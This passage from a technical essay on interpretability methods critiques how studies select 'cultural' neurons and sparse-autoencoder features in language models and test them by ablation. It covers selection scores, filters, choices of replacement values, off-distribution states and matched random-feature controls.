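Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in one culture or a few. With three cultures, a neuron active on 30% of Danish tokens and 3% of tokens from each of the other two has an entropy of 0.57 (using natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all three has the maximum entropy, 1.10. A neuron active on 0.3% of Danish tokens and 0.03% of tokens from each of the other two also has an entropy of 0.57, although it is almost never active, so LAPE also requires a minimum activation rate in at least one language. Namazifard and Galke keep the 1%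 of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Their cultural texts are mostly in the language of the culture, so a neuron for Danish grammar would look like a neuron for Danish culture. To separate the two, they run LAPE on Wikipedia in each language and subtract the result. If $\mathbb{C}_m$ is the set of neurons for culture $m$ and $\mathbb{L}_k$ the set for its language, the "pure" culture neurons are

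$$\mathbb{P}_m = \mathbb{C}_m \setminus \mathbb{L}_k.$$

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons in their four models remained after the subtraction. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B, few remained for Danish and German, but 63% did for Chinese.

The subtraction depends on a sharp cut-off. A neuron with an entropy just above the lowest 1% on the language test counts as unrelated to language, even if it is nearly as specific to Danish as the neurons the subtraction removes. Some neurons for Danish culture will also end up in the language set by mistake, because Danish Wikipedia contains a lot about Denmark. The cultural texts come from 69 datasets that include poetry, tweets, idioms and survey statements, and the mixture differs between cultures. A neuron for the style of tweets could look cultural if one culture's collection has more tweets.

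Yamamoto and colleagues also object that the method ignores negative activations, which carry information too, and that it counts every token equally, even though most tokens in a text about Denmark have no cultural content.

Namazifard and Galke report that no neuron belonged to the pure sets of all six cultures and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method was very unlikely to find such a neuron, because it excludes neurons with high entropy, and a neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy.

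### Activation times gradient

The scores described so far depend only on when a feature is active, but an active feature may have no effect on the answer, as Arif and colleagues' null result showed. Yamamoto and colleagues' selection procedure, CULNIG, instead estimates how much each neuron contributes to the right answer.

Let $P(u)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer when one neuron has activation $u$ and the input stays the same. If the neuron's actual activation is $\bar u$, the effect of zeroing it is $P(\bar u)-P(0)$. To avoid a separate run for every neuron, approximate $P$ by a straight line through its value at $\bar u$:

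$$P(u) \approx P(\bar u) + \frac{\partial P}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\bar u}\,(u-\bar u).$$

Setting $u=0$ and rearranging gives

$$P(\bar u) - P(0) \approx \bar u\;\frac{\partial P}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\bar u},$$

which is the neuron's activation times the gradient. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 has a score of 0.2, so zeroing it should lower the probability of the right answer by about 20 percentage points. If no later part of the model uses the neuron, the gradient is zero and so is the score, however active the neuron is. A single forward and backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron at once, and scoring all the neurons in a model took at most four hours.

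The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong when the model gives the right answer a probability near 1. Suppose this probability is $P(u)=1/(1+e^{-(3u-1)})$ and the neuron's activation $u$ is 2. The probability is then 99.3% and the curve is almost flat, so the score predicts a loss of 4 percentage points. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability to 26.9%, a loss of 72 points. The method can therefore miss neurons that matter most for the model's highest-probability answers.

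For each question, CULNIG takes the neuron's highest score at any token. It then adds up these scores over all questions, weighting each by the probability $P$ of the right answer, because Yamamoto and colleagues expect confident answers to be more informative. The weighting partly offsets the flattening of the probability curve, which shrinks the gradient as $P$ approaches 1. If a neuron has a fixed effect on the right answer's logit (the model's output for that answer before conversion to a probability), the gradient is proportional to $P(1-P)$ and the weighted score to $P^2(1-P)$, so questions count most when $P$ is about two thirds.

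Yamamoto and colleagues use each neuron's highest score across tokens. When they used the average instead, they selected neurons whose removal barely affected the benchmarks, probably because most tokens have nothing to do with culture. However, the maximum ignores any token at which the neuron lowers the probability of the right answer. It also estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron at only one token, while the ablation zeroes it at every token, along with thousands of other neurons.

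### Filtering out the answer format and the country's name

A gradient score doesn't separate cultural knowledge from the other things a model needs to answer a multiple-choice question. Neurons that help the model answer with a letter, or that respond to the name "UK", also raise the probability of the right letter, so CULNIG has a separate filter for each of these two kinds.

To control for the answer format, Yamamoto and colleagues delete the question and keep the rest of the prompt. For the British snack question, this leaves the four options and the instruction to choose a letter. They compute each neuron's score on these stripped prompts and subtract it from the score on the full prompts. The top 1% of neurons in the MLPs and the top 0.2% in the attention modules go on to the next step.

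The subtraction is probably incomplete, because the model gives the right option a lower probability without the question, and the weighting then shrinks the amount subtracted. Deleting the whole question removes its topic as well as its country, so the filter can't catch neurons for understanding questions or recalling facts in general. Deleting only the country would be a stricter control. Yamamoto and colleagues did this in a side experiment that selected neurons with NormAd instead of BLEnD.

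The filter for names is CountryRC, the reading test with country names from the previous section. In one of its passages, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, only one company replies, and he spends the summer working there. The question is which country he went to. The model has to recognise the country's name and carry it to the answer, but it needs no knowledge of the country. ChatGPT wrote fifty such items with blanks for the names, and the same items are used for every country. Half are for selection and half for evaluation. CULNIG discards any neuron that scores in the top 1% on the selection half.

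This filtering step made a large difference in two of the six models. Without it, removing the selected neurons cut accuracy on CountryRC from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.13% in Phi-4. With it, accuracy was 96% and 100%, respectively. In the other four models, accuracy stayed above 98% either way.

A score of 0% is odd, though, because a model that had only lost track of the country's name would guess among four options and score about 25%. The models more likely failed to give a valid answer, so the filter seems to catch neurons for answering multiple-choice questions as well as neurons that detect country names. The neuron counts for Gemma-3-12B support this. The cut-offs select about 8,160 neurons, and the CountryRC filter removed only about 70 of them, leaving 8,087. When Yamamoto and colleagues skipped the subtraction for answer format, the filter removed nearly 1,700, leaving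 6,494. Most of the additional neurons removed presumably handle the format, since the stripped prompts contain no question about a country.

In Llama, the filter removed about 700 neurons, or 14% of the candidates, a much larger share than in any other model. Some similar neurons probably rank just below the 1% cut-off and stay in the selection. This might help explain why Llama also lost so much on CommonsenseQA.

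Whether the filter is appropriate also depends on what the experimenter claims. A neuron that carries "UK" from the question to the place where the model looks up British snacks is necessary for a culturally conditioned task, because without it the model can't adapt its answer to the country. Discarding it makes sense if the claim is about cultural knowledge. If the claim is that certain features let the model take the country into account, the filter discards some of them.

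### Neurons for one country

CULNIG has a variant that selects neurons for one country at a time. It computes the scores from that country's questions only, takes the top 0.3% and applies the same two filters. It then compares the neuron's score for the country, $s^{(c)}$, with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the 16 countries and regions in BLEnD:

$$z^{(c)} = \frac{s^{(c)}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

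Neurons with $z^{(c)}$ below 0.5 drop out. Unlike the raw differences in the SAE study, this score doesn't depend on the neuron's scale.

The cut-off is lenient. Suppose a neuron has the same high score for 12 of the 16 places and zero for the other four. Its $z$ is 0.58 for each of the 12, so it passes as specific to all of them, provided it is also in the top 0.3% for each. It would fail only if it had the high score for 13 or more. "Specific" therefore means only that a neuron contributes more for this country than for the average one. The number of neurons also differs a lot between models, with 2,977 for the UK in Gemma-3-12B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B.

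### Whether the same features come up again

If a feature represents something about British culture, it should rank highly however the experimenter words the questions. Zou and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each item in five ways, found the top features for each version and measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard similarity. For two lists $A$ and $B$, this is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

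$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

They report that the overlap was significantly higher between paraphrases than between unrelated statements about different cultures, but they give no figures. They conclude that the features respond to meaning rather than to particular words.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the example paraphrases all keep the country's name. "What is the most famous traditional sport in the UK?" becomes "What is the most renowned traditional sport in the UK?", and a detector for the name "UK" would be equally active on both. The baseline changes the name along with everything else, so a name detector would pass the test perfectly. A better test would replace the name in some paraphrases with a description, such as "the country whose capital is London", and use different questions about the same country as the baseline.

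Zou and colleagues also compared questions with fill-in-the-blank (cloze) sentences, such as "The most famous traditional sport in the UK is: __". In the early and middle layers, the overlap between the two formats' top features for the same culture was lower than the baseline overlap for different cultures. It rose above the baseline at around layer 19 and reached about 25% in the last layers, where the baseline was less than 10%. They give the length of the feature lists as five in one place and ten in another. With either length, a Jaccard similarity of 25% means that the lists share 40% of their features (two of five gives 2/8, and four of ten gives 4/16).

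About 40% of the top features are the same whether the experimenter selects them with questions or with cloze sentences. That is far more than chance, since an SAE has tens of thousands of features, but the other 60% or so depend on which format is used. Some of the shared features may be name detectors, because both formats contain the country's name.

The result for early layers is strange. Zou and colleagues attribute it to the top features there, which they say mostly respond to the format of the prompt. But such features should be equally active for all cultures, which would give them specificity scores near zero and keep them off the list. Perhaps the ranking gave some weight to activation itself, as their description of the ablation also suggests.

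CULNIG's selection similarly varies with the benchmark. Yamamoto and colleagues selected 7,989 neurons in Gemma-3-12B using NormAd and 8,087 using BLEnD, and 1,347 neurons were in both sets. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than 100, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but five out of six neurons in the BLEnD set are absent from the NormAd set. An experimenter who wants a more stable set can keep only the features that rank highly in several formats or benchmarks, but that set will be smaller and removing it will have a weaker effect.

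### Separate questions for selection and evaluation

Any method that searches through a million features will find some that matter only for the questions used in the search. One neuron might help with a single question about silat, and another with a question whose right answer is "jelly". If the experimenter removes thousands of such neurons and then tests the model on the same questions, accuracy will fall even if none of them has a wider role in cultural reasoning. The random-feature control doesn't correct for this because the random features weren't selected using those questions, so the gap between the two ablations includes the effect of the search.

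The remedy is to select features on one set of questions and test them on another that is different enough. BLEnD turns its 500 questions into about 306,000 multiple-choice items by changing the country and the wrong options, so a random split would put near-copies of the same question in both sets. Yamamoto and colleagues instead split it by topic, selecting neurons with questions about food, sport and work and testing with questions about education, family and holidays. They use at most five versions of each question to stop a few questions from dominating, which leaves 12,701 items for selection and 10,331 for the test.

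A drop on the second half shows that the neurons do more than support particular facts about food or sport. But the two halves have the same countries, instructions and answer format, so removing neurons that handle any of those would also cause a drop. CulturalBench and NormAd, which Yamamoto and colleagues also used for testing, are more independent because other people wrote the questions.

Zou and colleagues report no such split, and their dataset has the sport question both in plain form and as a multiple-choice item. The risk is smaller in their case because they choose at most ten features per layer, by average activation over many questions, and the averages don't depend on whether the model answers correctly. Namazifard and Galke evaluate on 100,000 held-out tokens per culture. This guards against memorised passages but not against the difference in genres, because the held-out text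 comes from the same collection.

Test data can also influence the selection through its settings. Yamamoto and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off after removing more and more neurons from Gemma-3-12B and watching the scores on the test benchmarks. Beyond 1%, the cultural scores fell no faster than those on QNLI and CommonsenseQA. Choosing the cut-off this way makes the result for Gemma-3-12B look slightly stronger than it is, but they applied the same cut-offs to the other five models without adjusting them. In the SAE study, the equivalent setting is the layer. Zou and colleagues ran the ablation at every layer and highlighted the one with the largest drop, so part of that drop may be due to chance, although the neighbouring layers also showed large effects. The safest procedure is to divide the questions into three parts and use one to rank the features, one to choose the cut-off and the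 layer, and one for the final test.

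## Removing the features from the running model

After choosing the features, the experimenter runs the model on the test questions with a short function attached to a layer. The function receives the model's state at each token, alters it and passes it to the later layers. Studies differ in how the function alters the state, and some use the same name for operations with quite different results.

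### Setting neurons to zero

A neuron is easy to remove. In the MLPs of most recent models, neuron $j$ contributes a fixed vector $w_j$, scaled by the product of a gate $g_j$ and a second number $u_j$, so the layer adds

$$M = \sum_j g_j\,u_j\,w_j$$

to the state. Setting $g_j$ to zero deletes $w_j$ from the sum and leaves the other terms alone. Yamamoto and colleagues mask gate neurons, which in their formula for a neuron's effect means setting them to zero.

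They also mask neurons in the attention modules, where the effect is less clear. The queries and keys determine which tokens attention copies information from, and the values determine what it copies. Zeroing an entry in a value vector removes some of the copied content, but zeroing one in a query or key vector mainly changes where the content comes from.

### Zeroing, subtracting and projecting

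With SAE features there is more than one way to do it. Let $z_i$ be the activation of SAE feature $i$ and $v_i$ its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The experimenter can set $z_i$ to zero in the SAE's list of activations and decode the rest. This replaces the whole state $a$ with the SAE's copy $\hat a$, minus one feature:

$$a' = \hat a - z_i v_i.$$

Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original state instead keeps the reconstruction error $a-\hat a$ in place:

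$$a' = a - z_i v_i.$$

Projection ignores the activation and removes everything in the state that lies along the feature's direction:

$$a' = a - (v_i\cdot a)\,v_i.$$

A small example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the state has two numbers and two features are active. The UK feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and a sport feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. Leaving out the bias, the SAE's reconstruction is 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). If the true state is (5.5, 3), the reconstruction error is (0.5, −1). The last two columns give the state's component along each direction, which is what a later layer would pick up if its weights pointed that way.

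| Operation | State | Along UK | Along sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.5, 3) | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Zero and decode | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Subtract the contribution | (3.5, 3) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Project out the direction | (0, 3) | 0 | 2.4 |

Projection removes 5.5 along the UK direction, of which only 2 came from the UK feature. Another 3 came from the sport feature, which overlaps with it, and 0.5 from the reconstruction error. A later layer that must detect that the question is about sport loses more than half of its signal. Subtraction does less harm to the sport feature, but it leaves 3.5 along the UK direction, so a later layer that reads along that direction may hardly be affected.

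The two operations differ even more on questions about other countries. If the question is about Indonesia and the UK feature is off, subtraction changes nothing. Projection still turns a state of (3, 4), which represents only sport, into (0, 4). Projection can therefore lower scores on comparison tasks where the feature was never active, and the experimenter might take this as a sign that the feature has a general role.

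Most pairs of real SAE features overlap by much less than 0.6. But a real state is the sum of dozens of active features plus a constant offset, and the small overlaps can add up. For neurons, setting to zero and projecting out are the same operation, because each neuron has its own coordinate in the layer.

Removing a feature by projection and zeroing it out are different experiments, but published descriptions do not clearly distinguish them. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, remove features for particular languages by projection and say that this "zeroes out" the feature. Zou and colleagues give the same projection formula for their cultural features but describe the experiment as zeroing out the top 1, 5 or 10 of them. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the released code to see which experiment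 they ran.

With ten features, projection has a further complication. If the experimenter projects out the UK direction and then the sport direction, the state goes from (5.5, 3) to (0, 3) and then to (−1.44, 1.08). It now has a component of −1.44 along the UK direction, which was supposed to be gone, and doing the two in the opposite order gives yet another state. The fix is to remove the whole space that the directions span. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, then

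$$a' = a - QQ^{\top}a.$$

Subtraction seems the better default for testing an SAE feature, since it removes only what the SAE attributes to that feature. Projection is better suited to testing whether the model needs the direction, because it also removes information along the direction that the SAE's activation missed.

### The cost of the SAE itself

Zeroing features and decoding the result lowers performance for a reason unrelated to culture. The SAE's copy of the model's state is imperfect, so a model that runs on the copy does worse even with every feature left on. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this drop the splice cost and measure it as the rise in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) when the copy replaces the original state.

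The model uses information that the SAE leaves out. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the reconstruction error at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into a part that a linear function of the state can predict and a remainder. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The right baseline is therefore the model with the SAE in place and all features on. Delisle and Tan measure a feature's importance against this baseline. Suppose the intact model scores 57% on the cultural questions, the model with the SAE scores 52%, and zeroing the features lowers the score to 45%. The features account for 7 points of the drop, and inserting the SAE accounts for the other 5. A control that zeroes random features in the same SAE also includes that 5-point loss, so comparing the result with this control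 is fair even if comparing it with the intact model isn't.

This baseline is necessary even when the reconstruction score is high. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put most of the variation between states along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which gives it a high score. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of the remaining variance that the SAE fails to explain is about $1/(1-w)$ times the fraction it fails to explain overall. Delisle and Tan measured $w$ at 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.969 in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives factors of about 3 and 32. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Most information about culture is presumably outside that direction. Some public SAEs are much less affected because their training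 normalises the states. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, the factor was about 2.1.

Subtraction avoids the splice cost altogether. If the experimenter subtracts nothing, the state is exactly the original one, so the intact model is the baseline. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, use a general version of it,

$$a' = a + (\tau - z_i)\,v_i,$$

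where $\tau$ is the activation that the feature should have afterwards. Setting $\tau=0$ gives plain subtraction. The price is that the reconstruction error may carry the same information as the feature. If cultural scores don't fall, the model might not need the feature, or it might be getting what it needs from the error.

### Replacing the feature with another value

Other choices of $\tau$ give other kinds of ablation, which are useful because zero can be an unusual value. A neuron whose activation is usually near 3 carries information when it moves away from 3, so setting it to zero gives the later layers a strong and misleading signal. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average instead. A typical SAE feature is off on most text, so its average is small and mean ablation is often close to zero ablation.

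The effect of the ablation depends on which questions go into the average. The name detector from the previous section has an activation of 6 on UK questions and 0 on questions about Indonesia and South Korea. Its mean over all three countries is 2, so replacing 6 with 2 removes most of the signal. If the experimenter averages over UK questions only, the mean is 6 and the ablation changes nothing. The average should include the same number of questions about each country in the test.

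How activations are averaged over tokens can also cause problems. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take a feature's highest activation within a stretch of text, average it over many prompts, and set the feature to that average at every token in the stretch. A feature that is normally active on one token in ten is then active on all ten, which is closer to steering than to removal.

Resample ablation replaces a feature's value with its value on another question chosen at random, while counterfactual ablation uses a question that differs only in the relevant respect. For example, "What is the most famous traditional sport in the UK?" could be paired with the same question about Indonesia. The new value is natural, but it gives the model information about the wrong country. If the model then answers "silat", the feature clearly affects which country the model answers for, but the score may fall below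 the no-country score.

A prompt without the country is probably a better source of replacement values for testing necessity. If the features carry all the model's information about which country is meant, replacing their values should lower the score to the no-country score and no further. The two prompts need to line up token by token. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this alignment as essential to this kind of ablation. Replacing "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" with a sentence about Thursday, as in the placebo test, keeps the rest of the prompt aligned if both sentences have the same number of tokens.

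Li and Janson also point out that counterfactual ablation can leave the model with useful information, because the replacement value still depends on the rest of the question. In the sport example, a feature that combined country and topic would still indicate sport. This is an advantage if the experimenter wants to remove only the country, but it can be a flaw for other claims.

### Optimal ablation

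Li and Janson's own method looks for the constant that does the least harm. For a feature $i$, it is

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x;\,z_i=c),\;M(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on question $x$, $M(x;z_i=c)$ is its output with the feature fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for $c^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

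A replaced value can do damage in two ways. It can delete information that the model needed, or it can "spoof" the later layers by giving them false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the question as a different one, or put it in a state that no training text ever produced. A study of necessity needs to measure the damage from deletion. The best constant, $c^*$, has no information about the particular question, so it deletes as much as zero or the mean does. If zero causes a larger drop than $c^*$, the difference must be due to spoofing.

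No replacement chosen independently of the question can do less damage on average than $c^*$. Resampling, for example, means picking a random constant each time, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. They removed attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. So for a typical component, roughly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the disruptive effect of the zeros themselves.

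The share should be smaller for SAE features, because the later layers often receive input in which a given feature is off, but rarely receive all zeros from an attention head. It may still not be small, though, and a cultural ablation that uses only zeros can't show whether it is. If optimal ablation is used for culture, the questions for fitting the constant should cover all the countries, because the best constant for UK questions alone will be the feature's usual value on those questions. The fitting questions should also be separate from the test questions.

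### States that never occur naturally

Changing one feature can produce an unnatural combination of feature values even if the new value is ordinary on its own. In the unmodified model, a prompt containing the word "UK" always turns on the features that respond to the UK. If an ablation turns those features off while the word is still in the prompt, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

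Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show geometrically how an intervention can produce an unnatural state. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They also measured the shift for three common interventions in real models, including passing the state through an SAE without ablating anything. In all three, the altered states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

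Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a tiny network in which shifting a state towards class A makes the network output "A", as expected. In one of the two cases they test, that output comes entirely from a neuron that is never active on real examples of class A.

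Ablation can also activate a neuron that is normally silent. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(p-q)$, where $p$ is the strength of the word "UK" in the state and $q$ is the strength of the UK feature. On natural text, $p$ and $q$ are always equal, so the neuron is silent. If the experimenter sets $q$ to zero, the neuron fires at strength $p$ and adds something unrelated to British culture to the state. Accuracy may then fall even though the model could have done the task without $q$.

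Removing SAE features can cause a similar problem. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each active at 5, add up to (8, 0) because their second components cancel. Removing the first leaves (4, −3), so the second component is now −3 instead of 0. Delisle and Tan found that this accounts for much of the damage in some models. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two small Pythia models, they took the 50 features whose removal did the most harm and found that removing only the part of each that was perpendicular to the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

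Those features were also unstable. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE for GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart. In the two models that Zou and colleagues studied, 92% of the top features came back for Gemma-2-9B and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B. Features that stand out for one country are unlikely to be of this kind, since the dominant direction doesn't depend on the country. But about 1% of all features are, so a random-feature control may include one, and it's worth checking how closely each removed feature aligns with the dominant direction.

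The distance between the altered state and natural ones is a poor guide to whether the result is misleading, although Grant and colleagues recommend reporting it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the benchmark, so Liu and Chen knew which of their 1.4 million interventions had relied on them. They then tested whether distance from natural states could identify the interventions that had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. On a task with gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task.

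An alternative test forces each neuron further along in the model to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same output, then measures how much of the result disappears. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

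Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular answer, which can succeed for the wrong reason. The test could be adapted to ablations, where the concern is that the model fails for the wrong reason. A model that has only lost track of the country should behave as it does when the prompt names none, so the experimenter could measure each later neuron's range on prompts without a country. If keeping the neurons within those ranges during the ablation raises the score to the no-country score, unusual activity caused the drop below that score.

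A less demanding check is to repeat the ablation with a different replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set groups of neurons and larger components to zero on six tasks, then repeated the experiments with mean values and reached the same conclusions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found less consistent results for single SAE features. The same intervention could help or hurt the right answer depending on the method, the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. If a cultural feature seems necessary under zeroing but not under mean or optimal ablation, the drop in performance is more likely to come from the zero value disrupting the model than from the loss of the feature.

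### One layer or many

Zou et al. and Deng et al. both ablate one layer at a time. This shows at what depth the feature matters and keeps the change small. But information can easily bypass an ablation at a single layer. By layer 20, attention may already have copied the country from "UK" to the end of the prompt, in a form that the chosen feature doesn't cover. Later layers may also restore what the ablation removed, which is known as self-repair.

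Yamamoto and colleagues remove neurons from all layers at once, which closes off more of these routes. But the result no longer identifies a particular stage of processing, and the model's state moves further from any that occurs naturally. The problem compounds with SAEs, because the SAE at layer 21 receives a state that the ablation at layer 20 has already altered, and it was not trained on such states. If the experimenter decodes at every layer, the degradation from splicing in each SAE's output also adds up.

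Removing features from a single layer makes sense for finding out where to intervene. To test whether the features are necessary, removing them from a block of neighbouring layers is more convincing, because a model that loses one layer's features may still give the same answer only because the next layer has a copy.

### Which tokens to change

Removing a feature only at the country's name tests whether the model identifies the country there, while removing it at the last token tests whether the feature matters when the model produces its answer. The two tests can give opposite results for the same feature.

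Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited single SAE features in Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. They selected features that predicted wrong answers and discarded those that depended too much on the answer letter, prompt wording, option order or topic. Editing the remaining features in the question or the options changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than editing random active features did. Features selected by a different method had larger effects at the last token, but 95.5% of them failed the same screening. The model settles on a letter at the last token, so a cultural ablation limited to that position is especially likely to affect how the model handles the answer format.

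Ablating at every token is the most thorough option, but it is best to skip the first. The first token often has a very large, nearly constant state, and other tokens direct unneeded attention to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction held 97% of the variance with the first token included and 3% without it. Projecting a direction out of that state could disturb the whole model, and the token carries no information about the UK. For open answers, the ablation also has to continue while the model writes. Otherwise the model can recover the country from the prompt as soon as it has written the first new word.

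### How many features to remove

Removing too few features risks missing an effect because others do the same job. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, editing one feature rarely changed the model's answer, even when it shifted the probabilities. Deng and colleagues found features that back each other up. In some layers of Gemma-2-2B, removing the two strongest French features together hurt the model's predictions of French text by clearly more than the sum of removing each alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. (In six layers, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish.)

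Removing too many features damages the model in general. Zou and colleagues stop at ten because the mean activations beyond that are usually below 1, which they consider negligible. That isn't a safe rule, because a feature active on only a few questions has a low mean but could still determine those answers.

The number of features removed is also a poor measure of how much the ablation changes the model's state. Subtracting ten features that are all inactive at a given token changes nothing, while subtracting one strong feature can remove a large part of the state. It helps to report the relative size of the change, $\lVert a'-a\rVert/\lVert a\rVert$, along with the score at several feature counts. A score that falls steadily as more features are removed is easier to interpret than a single drop at ten.

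### Checking that the removal worked

Before interpreting the scores, the experimenter should confirm that the ablation worked as intended. Subtraction should change the state wherever the feature was active and nowhere else. Once the function is detached, the model should give exactly its original output.

The next step is to pass the altered state through the SAE again and read the feature's activation, which may not be zero. In the two-number example, subtracting the UK feature left the state (3.5, 3), which equals 1.25 times the UK direction plus 3.75 times the sport direction. An encoder could therefore still find some of the UK feature, because part of the reconstruction error resembled it. This is why Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe their target activation as nominal. Other features may also switch on in response, such as one for British English. Repeating the measurement a few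 layers later shows whether the feature has come back.

The model's states may still encode the country after the feature is removed. To test this, the experimenter can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the country from the altered states. A probe trained on the original states might fail just because the removal shifted them, so the experimenter needs to train a new one on the altered states and test it on questions it hasn't seen. Reading the state at the end of the prompt keeps the probe from just detecting the tokens of the country's name.

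The probe will probably still identify the country in most cases, because projecting ten directions out of a Gemma-2-9B state leaves 3,574 dimensions that can encode it. If the probe's accuracy goes from 95% to 94% and the cultural score doesn't move, the ablation hasn't tested whether the model needs information about the country, because that information is still there. If the probe still works but the score drops sharply, the model may depend on the particular form in which the feature provided the information. The drop may also occur because the ablated state is unlike those the model normally produces, and comparing replacement values can help distinguish these explanations. A failed probe is stronger evidence that the information is gone, though a simple probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

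A behavioural test can complement the probe by checking whether the model can still carry a country's name through to its answer. In Yamamoto and colleagues' reading test with country names, all six models could do so without the filtered neurons, so a failure to read the name doesn't explain their lower scores on cultural questions.

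## Controls that separate selective from general damage

To separate selective from general damage, the experimenter runs the same tests after removing the target features and after removing random ones. Each result, compared with the intact model's, rules out a different explanation.

| Test | After removing the UK features | After removing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the UK | A drop is the effect to be explained | A much smaller drop rules out that any comparable removal would have the same effect |
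| The same questions about other countries | Stable scores rule out that the features serve the topic, the answer format or cultural questions in general | A drop as large as on UK questions rules out that UK questions are unusually fragile |
| Non-cultural tasks | Stable scores rule out damage to recall, reading or choosing among options | A drop after a large random removal rules out that the tasks are too easy to register damage |
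| Text quality | Stable perplexity on ordinary text rules out that the model has become incoherent | Stable perplexity rules out that the removal method itself spoils the text |

Studies often leave out the control questions about other cultures, which can change the conclusion. If ablating features selected for the UK lowers accuracy by 20 points on UK questions, 18 on Indonesian ones and 2 on arithmetic, the features matter for something that most cultural questions share, and calling them UK features would be wrong. Similarly, Yamamoto and colleagues found that disabling the neurons they had selected for Indonesia in Llama-3.1-8B lowered BLEnD scores for every culture. They suggest that these neurons may help the model understand the benchmark's task.

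### Why matching the number removed is not enough

The usual random-feature control removes as many random features as target features. This is a weak control for SAE features because most are inactive on any given input. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 80 are active at a typical token. If the control removes ten random features, none of them is active at about 95% of tokens, so subtracting them there changes nothing. The ten target features, by contrast, may all be active at once, because the experimenter chose them for being active on the test questions.

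In a hypothetical example, ten UK features each have an activation of 5, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting all ten moves the state by $\sqrt{10\times 5^2}\approx 15.8$.

| Features removed | Active at a typical token | Size of the change | Accuracy on UK questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 70% |
| Ten UK features | 10 | 15.8 | 55% |
| Ten random features | 0.05 | usually 0 | 70% |
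| Ten features that are active as often | 10 | 3.2 | 68% |
| Ten features that are active as often and as strongly | 10 | 15.8 | 59% |

The UK features seem to account for 15 points when compared with ten random features, but only 4 when compared with the last row. Any change as large as the UK ablation would produce the other 11 points.

Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so removing random ones changes the model's state, but how often a neuron is active still matters. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, removed 1% of the MLP neurons from models that answer questions about images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a random 1% changed 4.7% of the answers. Removing the 1% most often active on a culture's questions changed 17.1% of the answers about that culture, and removing neurons selected in the same way for other cultures changed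 17.2% of the same answers. The difference from random neurons therefore did not depend on which culture the neurons were selected for.

### Better matches

The experimenter should first match control features to the ablated features by how often they activate. The experimenter should measure this frequency on the test questions, since a feature that activates often in general text may not activate on questions about breakfast.

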